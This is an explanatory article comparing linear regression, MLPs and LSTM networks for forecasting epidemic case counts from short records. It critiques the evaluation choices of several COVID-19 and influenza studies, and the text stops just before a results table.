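# Linear regression versus LSTM networks for forecasting epidemics from small datasets

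## What are the three models, and when is an epidemic dataset small?

Epidemic forecasting means predicting how many cases of an infectious disease will appear over the coming days, weeks or months. Hospitals use forecasts to plan beds and staff, and governments use them to time restrictions. Some forecasters build mechanistic models, which divide a population into groups (people who can catch the disease, people who have it, and people who have recovered or died) and calculate how many people move from one group to the next. Others fit a formula to the counts reported so far and use it to calculate the next ones, without modeling transmission.

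Linear regression multiplies each recent count by a weight and adds up the results. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced the LSTM, a neural network that carries an internal state from one time step to the next and typically has thousands of weights. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a neural network without such a state. In several studies of short outbreak records, linear regression has forecast better than the LSTM, even though an LSTM can represent patterns that no weighted sum can.

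### From case reports to training rows

Case data come in three forms. Incidence is the number of new cases reported in a day, week or month. Cumulative cases are all those reported since the start. Active cases are confirmed cases minus deaths and recoveries on a given day. Alaimo Di Loro, Divino and colleagues (2021), in *Nowcasting COVID‐19 incidence indicators during the Italian first outbreak*, give the bookkeeping that links them. If $I_t$ is the number of new cases on day $t$ and $O_t$ the number of deaths and recoveries, then the cumulative total $C_t$ and the active cases $A_t$ follow

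$$C_t = C_{t-1} + I_t, \qquad A_t = A_{t-1} + I_t - O_t .$$

The total can never fall, unless someone corrects an old figure, while active cases go up and down. Here is an invented outbreak of ten days:

| Day | New cases | Deaths and recoveries | Cumulative cases | Active cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| 4 | 13 | 1 | 32 | 31 |
| 5 | 18 | 2 | 50 | 47 |
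| 6 | 24 | 3 | 74 | 68 |
| 7 | 30 | 5 | 104 | 93 |
| 8 | 34 | 8 | 138 | 119 |
| 9 | 35 | 12 | 173 | 142 |
| 10 | 33 | 17 | 206 | 158 |

New cases peak on day 9. Active cases keep rising after that because more people still enter the count each day than leave it. The choice of series also changes how accurate a forecast looks. A miss of three cases on day 10 is a 9% error in new cases but a 1.5% error in the cumulative total.

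Real epidemic counts contain errors and delays. Many COVID-19 studies took their data from Johns Hopkins University, which estimated recoveries partly from local media reports. Secco and Conte (2022), in *To lockdown or not to lockdown*, repeat the university's warning that this estimate may be far too low, which would make the count of active cases too high. Alaimo Di Loro and colleagues note that Italian officials counted a death on the day it was reported, which could be weeks after it happened, and that the regions sent in their various figures with different delays. These researchers modeled only incidence, because successive values of active cases depend on one another in ways too complex for a manageable statistical model. Adding daily counts into weekly totals removes some of the reporting noise but leaves only one data point for every seven.

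To fit a model, a forecaster cuts the series into rows. Each row holds a few earlier values, the lags, and one later value, the target. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, use the term forecast origin for the last known point, and the horizon is the distance from there to the target. With three lags and a horizon of one day, the new cases in the toy outbreak give seven rows:

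| Three days before | Two days before | One day before | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 9 | 13 (day 4) |
| 6 | 9 | 13 | 18 (day 5) |
| 9 | 13 | 18 | 24 (day 6) |
| 13 | 18 | 24 | 30 (day 7) |
| 18 | 24 | 30 | 34 (day 8) |
| 24 | 30 | 34 | 35 (day 9) |
| 30 | 34 | 35 | 33 (day 10) |

Each row shares three of its four numbers with the next, so the seven rows provide much less evidence than seven independent rows would. In general, a series of $N$ points with $p$ lags and a horizon of $K$ steps yields $N - p - K + 1$ rows. Forecasting three days ahead instead of one would reduce the seven rows to five.

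### Linear regression, the MLP and the LSTM

Linear regression on lags computes the forecast $\hat y$ as a weighted sum plus a constant:

$$\hat y_{t+K} = b + w_1 y_t + w_2 y_{t-1} + \dots + w_p y_{t-p+1} .$$

Fitting means finding the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors over the training rows. A computer solves for them directly, and the same rows always give the same weights, as long as the rows determine them uniquely. The inputs may come from several series or from outside the outbreak. Nakıp, Çopur and Güzeliş (2020), in *Curse of Small Sample Size in Forecasting of the Active Cases*, forecast active COVID-19 cases from 78 inputs. Forty-two came from the daily series of active cases, deaths and recoveries, and 36 were fixed facts about each country, such as its population density, median age and number of hospital beds. They fitted a separate model for each horizon from one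 to thirty days.

An MLP takes in the same row but places layers of neurons between the inputs and the forecast. Each neuron forms its own weighted sum and then bends it through a curve such as the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1. With two hidden layers, the calculation for a row of inputs $\mathbf{x}$ is

$$\mathbf{a}_1 = \tanh(W_1\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_1), \quad \mathbf{a}_2 = \tanh(W_2\mathbf{a}_1 + \mathbf{b}_2), \quad \hat y = \mathbf{w}_3\cdot\mathbf{a}_2 + b_3 .$$

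The tanh allows a rise in yesterday's count to raise the forecast when cases are few and lower it when they are many. Without it, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, which is linear regression again. But the tanh also means that the weights have no direct solution. Training starts from random values and adjusts them little by little to reduce the squared error, so two runs on the same rows can produce different weights.

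To an MLP the lags are just columns. Nothing in its structure marks one of them as more recent than another. An LSTM processes the values in order, one time step after the next, and at each step it combines the new input $\mathbf{x}_t$ with its own previous output $\mathbf{h}_{t-1}$. These are the equations of the standard network as Lu and Salem (2017), in *Simplified Gating in Long Short-term Memory (LSTM) Recurrent Neural Networks*, set them out, with the candidate $\mathbf{g}_t$ on a line of its own:

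$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbf{f}_t &= \sigma(W_f\mathbf{x}_t + U_f\mathbf{h}_{t-1} + \mathbf{b}_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
\mathbf{i}_t &= \sigma(W_i\mathbf{x}_t + U_i\mathbf{h}_{t-1} + \mathbf{b}_i) && \text{input gate}\\
\mathbf{o}_t &= \sigma(W_o\mathbf{x}_t + U_o\mathbf{h}_{t-1} + \mathbf{b}_o) && \text{output gate}\\
\mathbf{g}_t &= \tanh(W_c\mathbf{x}_t + U_c\mathbf{h}_{t-1} + \mathbf{b}_c) && \text{candidate}\\
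\mathbf{c}_t &= \mathbf{f}_t\odot\mathbf{c}_{t-1} + \mathbf{i}_t\odot\mathbf{g}_t && \text{cell state}\\
\mathbf{h}_t &= \mathbf{o}_t\odot\tanh(\mathbf{c}_t) && \text{output}
\end{aligned}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so each gate sets the fraction of a value that passes through. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication element by element. The forget gate sets how much of the old state is kept. The candidate is the new information from today's input, and the input gate sets how much of it is added to the state. The output gate sets how much of the state appears in the output.

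Suppose one unit holds a state of 0.8, with a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.2 and a candidate of 0.5. The new state is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. If the forget gate were 0.1, the new state would be 0.18 and most of the old state would be lost. If the gate stays at 0.9 each day, a little under half of today's state remains after a week. After the last time step, one more weighted sum turns $\mathbf{h}_t$ into a forecast.

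The 1997 LSTM design had no forget gate. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, describe how it was added later so the network could reset its own state. They also compared the standard LSTM with eight variants in 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. No variant was significantly better than the standard LSTM, and the forget gate and the tanh on the output were the most critical parts.

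An LSTM layer with $h$ units and $d$ inputs per time step has $4(h(h+d)+h)$ parameters. The three gates and the candidate each have $hd$ weights for the inputs, $h^2$ weights for the connections between units, and $h$ constants. The layer uses the same parameters at every time step, so including more lags does not add any.

| Model | Calculation | Adjustable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, 78 inputs | 78 + 1 | 79 |
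| MLP, 78 inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons | (78 × 32 + 32) + (32 × 32 + 32) + (32 + 1) | 3,617 |
| LSTM layer, 3 inputs per day, 32 units | 4 × (32 × 35 + 32) | 4,608 |

Nakıp and colleagues tried layer sizes of 4, 8, 16 and 32. With four neurons in each hidden layer, the MLP has 341 weights, more than four times as many as the regression. An LSTM layer of four units has 128 weights, not counting any layers after it. A model with more weights can fit more noise, though the number of weights can be a misleading guide to how much noise it actually fits.

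### Scoring a forecast

A model overfits when it fits accidents in the training data, so its error is low on that data and high on new data. To detect this, forecasters fit the model on the training data and measure its error on test data they have held back. In the textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos warn that the errors left after fitting do not reliably show how large true forecast errors will be. A random split mixes training and test dates, while a chronological split puts all the test dates after the training dates, as they are when forecasting a live outbreak.

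Two measures recur in studies of case counts. The root mean squared error, RMSE, is the typical size of a miss in the units of the series. The other, r², compares the squared error with that of predicting the mean $\bar y$ every time. Over $n$ test values,

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum (y_t - \hat y_t)^2}, \qquad r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y_t - \hat y_t)^2}{\sum (y_t - \bar y)^2} .$$

A perfect forecast has an r² of 1, and a forecast with an r² below 0 is worse than predicting the mean. The mean is easy to beat on a series with a strong trend, which is one reason for adding the persistence baseline, which predicts that the next value will equal the last one observed. Some series are random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus pure noise. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that persistence is in theory the best forecast for these series, and that any method that seems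 to beat it does so by chance.

In the toy outbreak, we can train a linear regression on the first five rows, with targets up to day 8, and test it on days 9 and 10. The best-fitting rule predicts each day's count as 2.75 times the previous day's count, minus 1.30 times the count two days before, minus 0.95 times the count three days before, minus 0.2. It fits the training rows almost perfectly, with an RMSE of 0.1 cases and an r² above 0.999. For days 9 and 10 it predicts 31.5 and 23.4, against true counts of 35 and 33, and the RMSE rises to 7.3. Persistence predicts 34 and 35, for an RMSE of 1.6.

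Here the linear regression, with four weights fitted to five rows, has overfitted. The example is harsh because the training rows all come from the period of growth, while the test falls at the peak, where the curve is nearly flat and persistence is hard to beat. It also shows that r² scores from different stretches of an epidemic are not comparable. Persistence scores 0.86 over days 2 to 10 but −1.5 on days 9 and 10 alone, because the two true values barely differ from their own mean.

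### How small is small?

No fixed number of observations separates small datasets from large ones. In *Forecasting very short time series*, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos reject the usual rules of thumb, including the minimum of 30 that some textbooks give for ARIMA models, a standard family of linear time-series models. The number needed grows with the number of parameters and with the noise. The only theoretical limit is that observations must outnumber parameters, but in practice a forecaster usually needs far more. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos ran an automatic ARIMA procedure on 144 series from a forecasting competition, each with fewer than 20 observations. It selected a model with no parameters for 54 series, one parameter for 73, and as many as three parameters for only two.

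Outbreak records are often short at first. Five weeks into a new epidemic, a forecaster may have 37 daily counts. If a model uses the 14 most recent counts to forecast 14 days ahead, those yield ten examples, before any are set aside for testing. Three years of weekly reports provide about 150 data points, and twenty years provide about 1,000. By comparison, the smallest of the three training sets Greff and colleagues used for their LSTMs contained 229 pieces of music averaging 61 time steps each, or about 14,000 steps in total.

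Panja, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EpiCastBench*, collected 40 epidemic datasets to compare forecasting models. They class a dataset as small below 100 observations per series, moderate from 100 to 500 and relatively large above that. A few of them show the spread:

| Dataset | Period | Observations per series | Number of series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis, China | 2014–2018 | 60 months | 31 |
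| COVID-19, Spain | March–May 2020 | 65 days | 19 |
| Dengue, Malaysia | 2019–2022 | 137 weeks | 15 |
| Influenza, United States | 2010–2020 | 521 weeks | 53 |
| COVID-19, India | April 2020–October 2021 | 554 days | 31 |
| Influenza, United States (longer record) | 1997–2020 | 1,200 weeks | 10 |

The last column matters because a forecaster can fit one model to many series at once, which gives the model more rows to train on. A model of one province with 60 months of data has 60 monthly counts, while a model pooled across 31 such provinces has 1,860. The extra rows help less when case counts in different places rise and fall together, and for some inputs they hardly help at all. Nakıp and colleagues pooled 71 countries and used 36 facts about each, such as median age and hospital beds. Each fact has the same value on every day of a country's data, so extra days add no information about its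 effect. For those inputs the sample is 71 countries, about two for each fact.

Complete waves are even scarcer. The Indian COVID-19 series and the shorter American influenza series have almost the same number of observations, and EpiCastBench classes both as large. But the influenza series covers ten seasons, which give a model ten examples of how growth slows, stops and reverses, while the Indian series covers only two national waves. Using daily instead of weekly counts would give seven times as many rows but no more peaks. Spain's dataset has 1,235 daily counts, from 65 days in 19 regions, and all of them come from the country's first wave.

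## What happened when the models were tested on the same early COVID-19 data?

In 2020, two research teams each fitted linear regression and an LSTM to the same early COVID-19 data and compared the errors. Nakıp and colleagues used half a year of daily counts from 71 countries. *Predicting COVID-19 Incidence Through Analysis of Google Trends Data in Iran* (Ayyoubzadeh, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues, 2020) used 37 days of data from a single country. Linear regression had clearly lower errors in both comparisons. Both teams attributed the LSTM's higher errors to a shortage of data, but their testing choices leave other explanations open.

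### Seventy-one countries, January to July 2020

By mid-2020, many groups had published COVID-19 forecasts, one reaching 60 days ahead, but few had much held-out data to test them on. Nakıp and colleagues examined how far ahead a forecast of active cases could stay accurate by comparing linear regression, an MLP and an LSTM at every horizon from 1 to 30 days, using data from January 22 to July 20, 2020.

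The daily inputs covered the previous 14 days. Four of the 36 country facts counted the days from a country's first confirmed case to a restriction such as school closures. Each had one fixed value per country, so a row for February could include the timing of a school closure in March, which a forecaster in February would not have known.

In their 2021 conference paper, *Comparative Study of Forecasting Models for COVID-19 Outbreak in Turkey*, Nakıp, Çopur and Güzeliş call their problem a "curse of small sample size", but they report having between 7,440 and 9,470 rows, depending on the forecast horizon, K. The number falls by 70 for each extra day of horizon, or about one row per country, as expected. They trained on 80% of the rows, roughly 6,000 to 7,600 examples, all from the same half-year in the same 71 countries.

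Many of the inputs overlapped. The correlation between a country's median age and its fertility, for instance, was −0.84. So Nakıp and colleagues ran each model under four settings:

- No selection, which keeps all 78 inputs.
- Pairwise correlation, which drops one input from each pair whose correlation exceeds a threshold.
- Recursive feature selection, which ranks the inputs by their weights in a linear regression and keeps however many give the best test score.
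- The lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, and the researchers kept the inputs whose weights were not zero.

Recursive selection kept all 78 inputs for linear regression but at most nine for the LSTM, nearly all of them from the daily series. The LSTM also did best with recursive selection. Nine values cover at most three complete days of three series, so the best LSTM's inputs contained very little history.

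The LSTM network had one LSTM layer followed by two ordinary layers. With four possible sizes for each layer, there were 64 possible LSTM networks and 16 possible MLPs. The largest LSTM network had 6,753 weights if it took in all three series each day, more than the number of training rows at the longest horizon. Both types of network were trained with Adam, a standard method for adjusting weights step by step, using a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 200 rows. Training ended after 600 passes through the data, or sooner if the error on the training rows did not fall for 30 passes in a row.

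Nakıp and colleagues scored each model by splitting the rows at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, repeating this ten times, and averaging the r² values. They call this 10-fold cross-validation, although that term normally means cutting the data into ten parts and testing on each part once.

Up to three days ahead, all three models had a test r² above 0.9. At longer horizons they differed widely:

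| | Linear regression | MLP | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training r² over all horizons | above 0.7 | above 0.9 | above 0.73 |
| Horizon at which test r² starts to drop sharply | 15 days | 3 days | 4 days |
| Best choice of inputs | lasso | recursive selection up to 5 days, then all inputs or lasso | recursive selection |
| Test r² at long horizons | below 0 after 20 days | below 0 after 20 days | below 0 after 15 days |

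Linear regression had the highest test score at every horizon except 30 days. At horizons beyond 20 days, no model beat predicting the mean every time. Even with its best inputs, the LSTM's score fell to −1.45 at 30 days, so its squared error was almost two and a half times that of predicting the mean.

The MLP clearly overfitted, since its training r² never fell below 0.9 while its test r² dropped sharply. The LSTM's case is less clear because its lowest training r² was about the same as linear regression's. At some horizons it may have fitted the training data no more closely than linear regression did, yet it forecast the test data worse.

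At 15 days, the test score of linear regression jumped under all four settings. Nakıp and colleagues suggest that this happened because nearly all patients develop symptoms within 14 days and because countries quarantined suspected cases for 14 days. Neither reason is convincing. The number of active cases rarely changes much overnight, so a model that forecasts day 15 well should also forecast days 14 and 16 fairly well. A real link through quarantine would therefore have raised the score over a range of horizons, not at 15 days alone. A lucky set of random splits at that horizon seems at least as likely, and it would affect all four settings if they shared the splits.

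The researchers then repeated the experiment on an extended dataset. Every model improved at every horizon, which is some evidence that more data helped, and linear regression now led at all thirty horizons. The MLP stayed accurate up to four days ahead instead of three, and the LSTM up to five instead of four. It is unclear how much data the extension added, because Nakıp and colleagues give July 20, 2020, as the end date of both datasets. The new scores also cast more doubt on the spike at 15 days. Linear regression reached an r² of only about 0.5 at that horizon on the extended data. If every score rose, its original score must have been even lower, which is hard to reconcile with the "high prediction accuracy" that the researchers report for that day.

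They also plotted forecasts for Turkey from March 26 to July 20. The one-day-ahead forecasts from all three models stayed close to the true curve except around the peak, between April 20 and May 10, and the LSTM missed the peak itself. Forecasts got worse at longer horizons, and linear regression was generally the closest. At 30 days, the MLP was close to the true values until May 1, and linear regression was close only in the first half of June. No model captured the overall course of the epidemic or the height of its peak. The plots suggest that linear regression's good average scores did not come from predicting turning points.

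### Problems with the 71-country test

The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than their scores. Nakıp and colleagues chose the best inputs for each model by its test score and then reported that same score, which makes every model look somewhat better than it was. This probably helped the networks more than linear regression, because the researchers also chose the networks' layer sizes this way, but the networks still performed worse.

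The stopping rule, on the other hand, hurt the networks. A network's error on its training rows can keep falling long after the network starts fitting noise, so researchers usually set aside validation rows and stop training when the error on those rows starts to rise. Nakıp and colleagues monitored the training error instead, so their procedure would not have stopped a network that was overfitting. With a better rule, the MLP and the LSTM might have lost by less, or even won at some horizons.

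The random split should have made the test easy for all three models, as random splits generally do with time series. Neighboring rows from the same country share 13 of their 14 days of history. With a fifth of the rows held out, about 96% of test rows have at least one such neighbor in the training set.

That makes the failure of linear regression very odd. It had at most 79 weights and, at a horizon of 20 days, roughly 6,500 training rows. If those rows were independent, a training r² of 0.7 would normally go with a test r² of about 0.69, and the overlap between neighboring rows should narrow the gap further. Instead, the test r² fell below zero, so too few rows cannot be the whole explanation.

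The pattern would make more sense if the splits had separated the data by country. This can happen when a table lists one country after another and software cuts it into consecutive blocks. The models would then have had to forecast countries they had never seen, after learning weights for 36 country facts from fewer than 70 countries. The sample really would be small, and linear regression would be expected to do better with the lasso, as it did. But this is a guess. Nakıp and colleagues describe the splits as random in 2020 and omit that description from their 2021 conference paper.

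They also had no persistence baseline, and r² can be high even for poor forecasts when the data mix very large and very small countries. If active cases grew by 2% a day everywhere, and the standard deviation of countries' counts was twice the mean, repeating today's count as the forecast for 20 days ahead would be a third too low in every country but still have an r² of about 0.87. Real epidemics are less regular, so persistence would probably have had a lower r² on the actual data. Still, an r² above 0.9 at three days may be no better than persistence, and an r² below zero at 20 days may reflect the choice of models more than how predictable the pandemic was.

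Given the same rows and pool of inputs, linear regression generalized to new rows better than the MLP or the LSTM at every horizon up to 29 days. The study supports this conclusion only for these data and inputs, and for networks trained in this way. These scores alone do not establish the broader claim that nobody could forecast active cases reliably beyond three days because the sample was too small. The researchers call the study "not conclusive" and suggest trying other networks, such as convolutional ones, though they expected the shortage of data to limit those too.

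### Thirty-seven days in Iran

Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues worked much closer to the start of an outbreak, forecasting Iran's new cases one day ahead with data up to March 18, 2020. They submitted their paper three days later. Their ten inputs were the previous day's new cases and the previous day's Google searches in Iran for nine terms and topics, including handwashing, ethanol and buying antiseptic.

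Google Trends reports searches for a term on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the term's peak. The researchers converted the case counts to the same range. Both scales depend on the highest value in the whole period, which a forecaster in early March could not have known. The highest case count was probably the 1,365 new cases announced on March 14 by Iran's Ministry of Health and Medical Education in its *Daily Situation Report on Coronavirus disease (COVID-19) in Iran* (2020). If so, one point on the scale equals about 14 cases.

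Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues used 10-fold cross-validation. Linear regression had an average RMSE of 7.562 points, or about 103 cases a day, with a standard deviation of 6.492 across folds. A three-layer LSTM had an average RMSE of 27.187 points, or about 371 cases a day, with a standard deviation of 20.705.

The standard deviations are nearly as large as the averages because each fold had at most four test rows, and some rows were far easier to predict than others. *Initial COVID-19 Outbreak*, a review of the epidemic in Iran, dates the country's first two announced cases to February 19, so about eight of the 37 rows had a target of zero. The count stayed below 50 for another eight days. A fold with several days from March is harder to predict than one made up of these early days, which are easy for almost any model.

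Because the folds were so small, the researchers tested the LSTM again with three folds instead of ten. Its RMSE fell by half, to 13.45 (standard deviation 7.90), even though it trained on about 25 rows instead of 33, which should have made it less accurate. Its score probably depended heavily on which rows landed in which fold and on the random weights it started from. *Predicting COVID-19 Incidence Using Google Trend and Data Mining Techniques* (Ayyoubzadeh, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues, 2020), an earlier preprint of the study, reports an identical score for linear regression but 28.487 for the LSTM, a difference that may also reflect this instability. The researchers give no three-fold score for linear regression, so the size of its lead in that test is unknown.

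Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues did not include a persistence baseline either, but Iran's published totals are enough to calculate one. Burghardt (2020), in *WHO Covid 2020 Jan-Aug daily C Iran.pdf*, lists the running totals from the World Health Organization's reports. The list repeats one total in place of another, and Iran's Ministry of Health and Medical Education gives the missing figure as 13,938 cases by March 15. Over the 37 days, persistence has an RMSE of 165 cases, or 12.1 points.

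That figure pools all 37 errors, whereas Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues averaged the RMSEs of separate folds, which usually gives a lower number. For folds of equal size, the two are linked by

$$\text{pooled RMSE} = \sqrt{(\text{average RMSE})^2 + (\text{standard deviation})^2} .$$

For linear regression this gives $\sqrt{7.562^2 + 6.492^2} \approx 10$. The folds were only roughly equal, so the pooled values for the three fitted models are approximate:

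| Forecast | Average RMSE over folds (standard deviation) | Pooled RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, 10 folds | 7.562 (6.492) | 10 |
| Persistence | – | 12 |
| LSTM, 3 folds | 13.45 (7.90) | 16 |
| LSTM, 10 folds | 27.187 (20.705) | 34 |
| Mean of the whole period | – | 36 |

In the 10-fold test, the LSTM was barely better than forecasting the average number of cases for every day. It did worse than persistence in both tests. Linear regression did better than persistence, but only by about two points, or 30 cases a day, and it had trained on days both before and after the ones it was forecasting. The comparison also depends heavily on a single day, March 6, when new cases jumped from 591 to 1,234. That jump accounts for 41% of the squared error of persistence.

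The fitted regression is close to persistence, which gives the previous day's cases a weight of 1 and adds nothing else. The regression's weight was 1.03, with a standard error of 0.17. The search data adjust this forecast, but some similar searches have weights with opposite signs. The weight was −1.58 for the Persian search term "Corona" but +1.55 for the topic of coronavirus, and −2.01 for hand sanitizer but +1.52 for antiseptic. People probably searched for these things on the same days, so the large weights mostly cancel out. Regression often produces such pairs when inputs are correlated and there are few rows of data. Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues interpret the search weights as signs that people were worried and looking for ways to protect themselves, but with ten inputs and 37 rows the individual weights are too unstable to support that.

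The LSTM may also have had no chance to use its memory. All ten inputs come from the previous day, and Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues do not mention a longer sequence. If the network processed one row at a time, its internal state started empty for every forecast, making it in effect a complicated MLP. The Iranian result is therefore good evidence that this LSTM was useless for next-day forecasts after five weeks of data, but weak evidence about LSTMs that receive several days of inputs in sequence. It also provides little support for the idea that Google searches improve forecasts beyond what the previous day's count provides.

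Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues found that the LSTM's training error was low but its test error varied widely between folds. They concluded, very likely correctly, that it had overfitted for lack of data. But they also took the low training error as a sign that the network could extract the pattern in the data, and they expected that with more data it "can outperform other models for this task". The low training error is weak evidence for this, because a network that had only memorized its 33 rows would also have a low training error. Nakıp and colleagues had about two hundred times as many rows, and their LSTM still did worse than linear regression at nearly every horizon.

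## Why do many other studies report that the LSTM wins?

Many other researchers have tried LSTMs on short epidemic records and found that they forecast best. The studies differ in disease, place and test, and several of the LSTM's wins depend on an easy test or a weak competing model. Eight studies from 2020 to 2025 cover most of the design choices that can decide the result.

*Time Series Analysis and Forecasting of COVID-19 Cases Using LSTM and ARIMA Models* (Barman, 2020) compares five LSTM designs with ARIMA. *Neural Network Based Country Wise Risk Prediction of COVID-19* (Pal, Sekh and colleagues, 2020) tunes a separate LSTM for each of 180 countries and reports errors less than half those of linear regression. *Strict baselines for Covid-19 forecasting and ML perspective for USA and Russia* (Sboev, Kudryshov and colleagues, 2022) uses two years of data from American states and Russian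 regions, and reports the lowest errors from LSTMs trained on many regions together. *Forecasting COVID-19 Case Counts Based on 2020 Ontario Data* (Silver and Digamarthi, 2023) reports forecasts that beat persistence in four counties around Toronto.

Two more studies forecast seasonal diseases. *LSTM-based recurrent neural network provides effective short term flu forecasting* (Amendolara, Sant and colleagues, 2023) forecasts influenza-like illness (ILI), measured as a share of doctor visits. It reports that the LSTM's error one week ahead was less than half that of the next best model. In *A Climate-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Generalizable Epidemic Forecasting* (Hong and Baker, 2025), an LSTM forecast respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) better than ridge regression, which penalizes large weights much as the lasso does.

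The last two studies show no clear win for the LSTM. *Hybrid ARIMA-LSTM for COVID-19 forecasting* (Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) reports in its abstract that an LSTM improved on ARIMA, but its results tables show lower errors for ARIMA. *Deep learning via LSTM models for COVID-19 infection forecasting in India* (Chandra, Jain and Chauhan, 2022) compares LSTM designs only with one another.

| Study | Series | Length | Test data | Horizon | Compared with |
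|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | Cumulative COVID-19 cases, four countries | About three months | Ten sequences | 1, 3 and 5 days | ARIMA |
| Pal and colleagues | COVID-19 cases, recoveries and deaths, 180 countries | 194 days | Last 25 days | 25 days | Linear, lasso and ridge regression, other networks |
| Chandra and colleagues | New COVID-19 cases in India, Delhi and Maharashtra | 531 days | Last 135 days, or random days | Up to 4 days | Other LSTM designs |
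| Sboev and colleagues | New COVID-19 cases, 137 regions | 706 days | Five successive periods | Total over 14, 28 or 42 days | Persistence, exponential smoothing, linear regression |
| Silver and Digamarthi | New COVID-19 cases around Toronto | 306 days | Five successive two-week periods | 1 day | Persistence, decision tree |
| Amendolara and colleagues | ILI in New England | 816 weeks | 20% or 33% of the weeks | 1, 5 and 10 weeks | Linear regression, MLP, boosted trees and others |
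| Mahmud and colleagues | COVID-19 cases, recoveries and deaths in Malaysia | 258 days | Last 39 days | Up to 7 days | ARIMA, ARIMA–LSTM hybrid |
| Hong and Baker | RSV hospital admissions, 34 US states | At least six years of weeks | Last 30% | 1 week | Ridge regression, boosted trees, other networks |

### Cumulative totals hide large errors

Suppose a country has had 100,000 cases and is adding 1,000 a day. A forecaster who expects 1,300 new cases tomorrow will be wrong by 30%. But the forecast for the total is 101,300 against a true value of 101,000, which is an error of only 0.3%. For a forecast one day ahead,

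$$\frac{|\hat C_{t+1} - C_{t+1}|}{C_{t+1}} = \frac{|\hat I_{t+1} - I_{t+1}|}{I_{t+1}} \times \frac{I_{t+1}}{C_{t+1}} .$$

New cases generally become a smaller share of the cumulative total as an outbreak ages, so the percentage error in the forecast total falls even if the forecasts get no better. When new cases make up 1% of the total, a forecast of no new cases is off by just 1%. A high r² doesn't show that the forecasts are good either. If a country adds 1,000 cases a day for ten days, predicting no new cases each day still gives an r² of 0.88 for the cumulative total.

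Barman used cumulative counts from the United States, Italy, Spain and Germany, starting on the day each country reached 100 cases and ending on May 25, 2020. He scored the forecasts by mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average error as a percentage of the true value. For forecasts one day ahead, ARIMA's errors ranged from 0.07% in Italy to 0.22% in Spain and Germany. A plain LSTM given three days of data had errors between 0.08% and 0.23%.

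These errors are percentages of total cases, so they can look small even when the forecast of new cases is poor. ARIMA's error in the United States was 0.15%, or about 2,250 of 1.5 million cases. The country was reporting roughly 20,000 new cases a day, so the error was about 11% of the daily count. Italy had about 230,000 cases in total and only some 600 new ones a day, so an error of 0.07% was about 160 cases, or a quarter of the daily count. The lowest error in the table therefore belongs to one of the weaker forecasts. An LSTM with two stacked layers had an average error of 5.1% over five days in the United States, which is worse than the error of about 4% from predicting no new cases at all.

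Across four countries, three horizons and four input lengths, ARIMA had a lower error than the plain LSTM in 28 of 48 comparisons, so the two were nearly even. The LSTM's results relied on an extra selection step, in which Barman trained each network from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on ten validation sequences. The test set also had only ten sequences, so chance could have affected the results considerably. In Germany, one LSTM had an error of 0.12% for the next day but only 0.08% averaged over the next five, although later days should be harder to forecast. Barman concludes that the models perform comparably and that ARIMA is the better choice when there are few training samples.

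### Random splits can reverse the ranking

Chandra and colleagues ran the same networks on a random and a chronological split, so their results show directly what the split does. They smoothed India's daily new cases with a three-day average and trained each network 30 times. Besides the plain LSTM, they tested a bidirectional one, which processes the input window both forward and backward, and an encoder–decoder, in which one LSTM condenses the window and a second produces the forecast. These are the average RMSEs for the whole country, in cases a day:

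| Network | Random split | Chronological split |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 19,734 | 35,540 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 21,058 | 37,948 |
| Encoder–decoder LSTM | 10,732 | 62,595 |

The encoder–decoder is the best of the three when the test days are chosen at random and by far the worst when they come after the training period. Randomly chosen test days fall close to training days, and smoothing makes nearby days even more alike, so a network can score well by interpolating between them. The chronological test started on May 16, 2021, just after the peak of India's second wave, and the networks had to forecast a decline from a level that appeared only once in their training data.

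Chandra and colleagues nevertheless recommend the encoder–decoder because of its random-split score. They also conclude that adding data from other states did not help much. But on the chronological split, using all the states as inputs reduced the bidirectional LSTM's error for India from 37,948 to 9,271, the lowest in either test.

A random split does not always give a lower error than testing on later days. In Delhi, the plain LSTM had an RMSE of 1,568 on random days and 266 on later ones. In Maharashtra, the figures were 4,762 and 1,925. This is probably because both places were well past their peaks by mid-May, so the later days had small counts and small errors, while the random days included the peaks. Because RMSE depends on the size of the counts, RMSEs from different days cannot be compared as measures of skill.

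Ordinary cross-validation has the same weakness as a random split, because the model trains on data from both before and after the test period. Amendolara and colleagues tested their flu model with three-fold cross-validation and again with every test period after the training data. For forecasts one week ahead, the average errors were similar, at 0.21 and 0.23 percentage points of ILI. For forecasts ten weeks ahead, the error rose from 0.38 with cross-validation to 0.72 when the test periods came last. Part of that rise comes from the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which the model forecast poorly when trained only on earlier years.

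### Was there a persistence baseline?

Of the eight studies, only Sboev and colleagues and Silver and Digamarthi report how well persistence did. The Toronto results show how much that comparison can change the picture. The LSTM took in 14 days of case counts, weather, indoor humidity, mobility and patients' ages. Silver and Digamarthi tested it on five successive two-week periods from October 15 to December 24, 2020, retraining it each time on all the earlier data and averaging over five random starts. They did this once for the daily count and once for its seven-day average:

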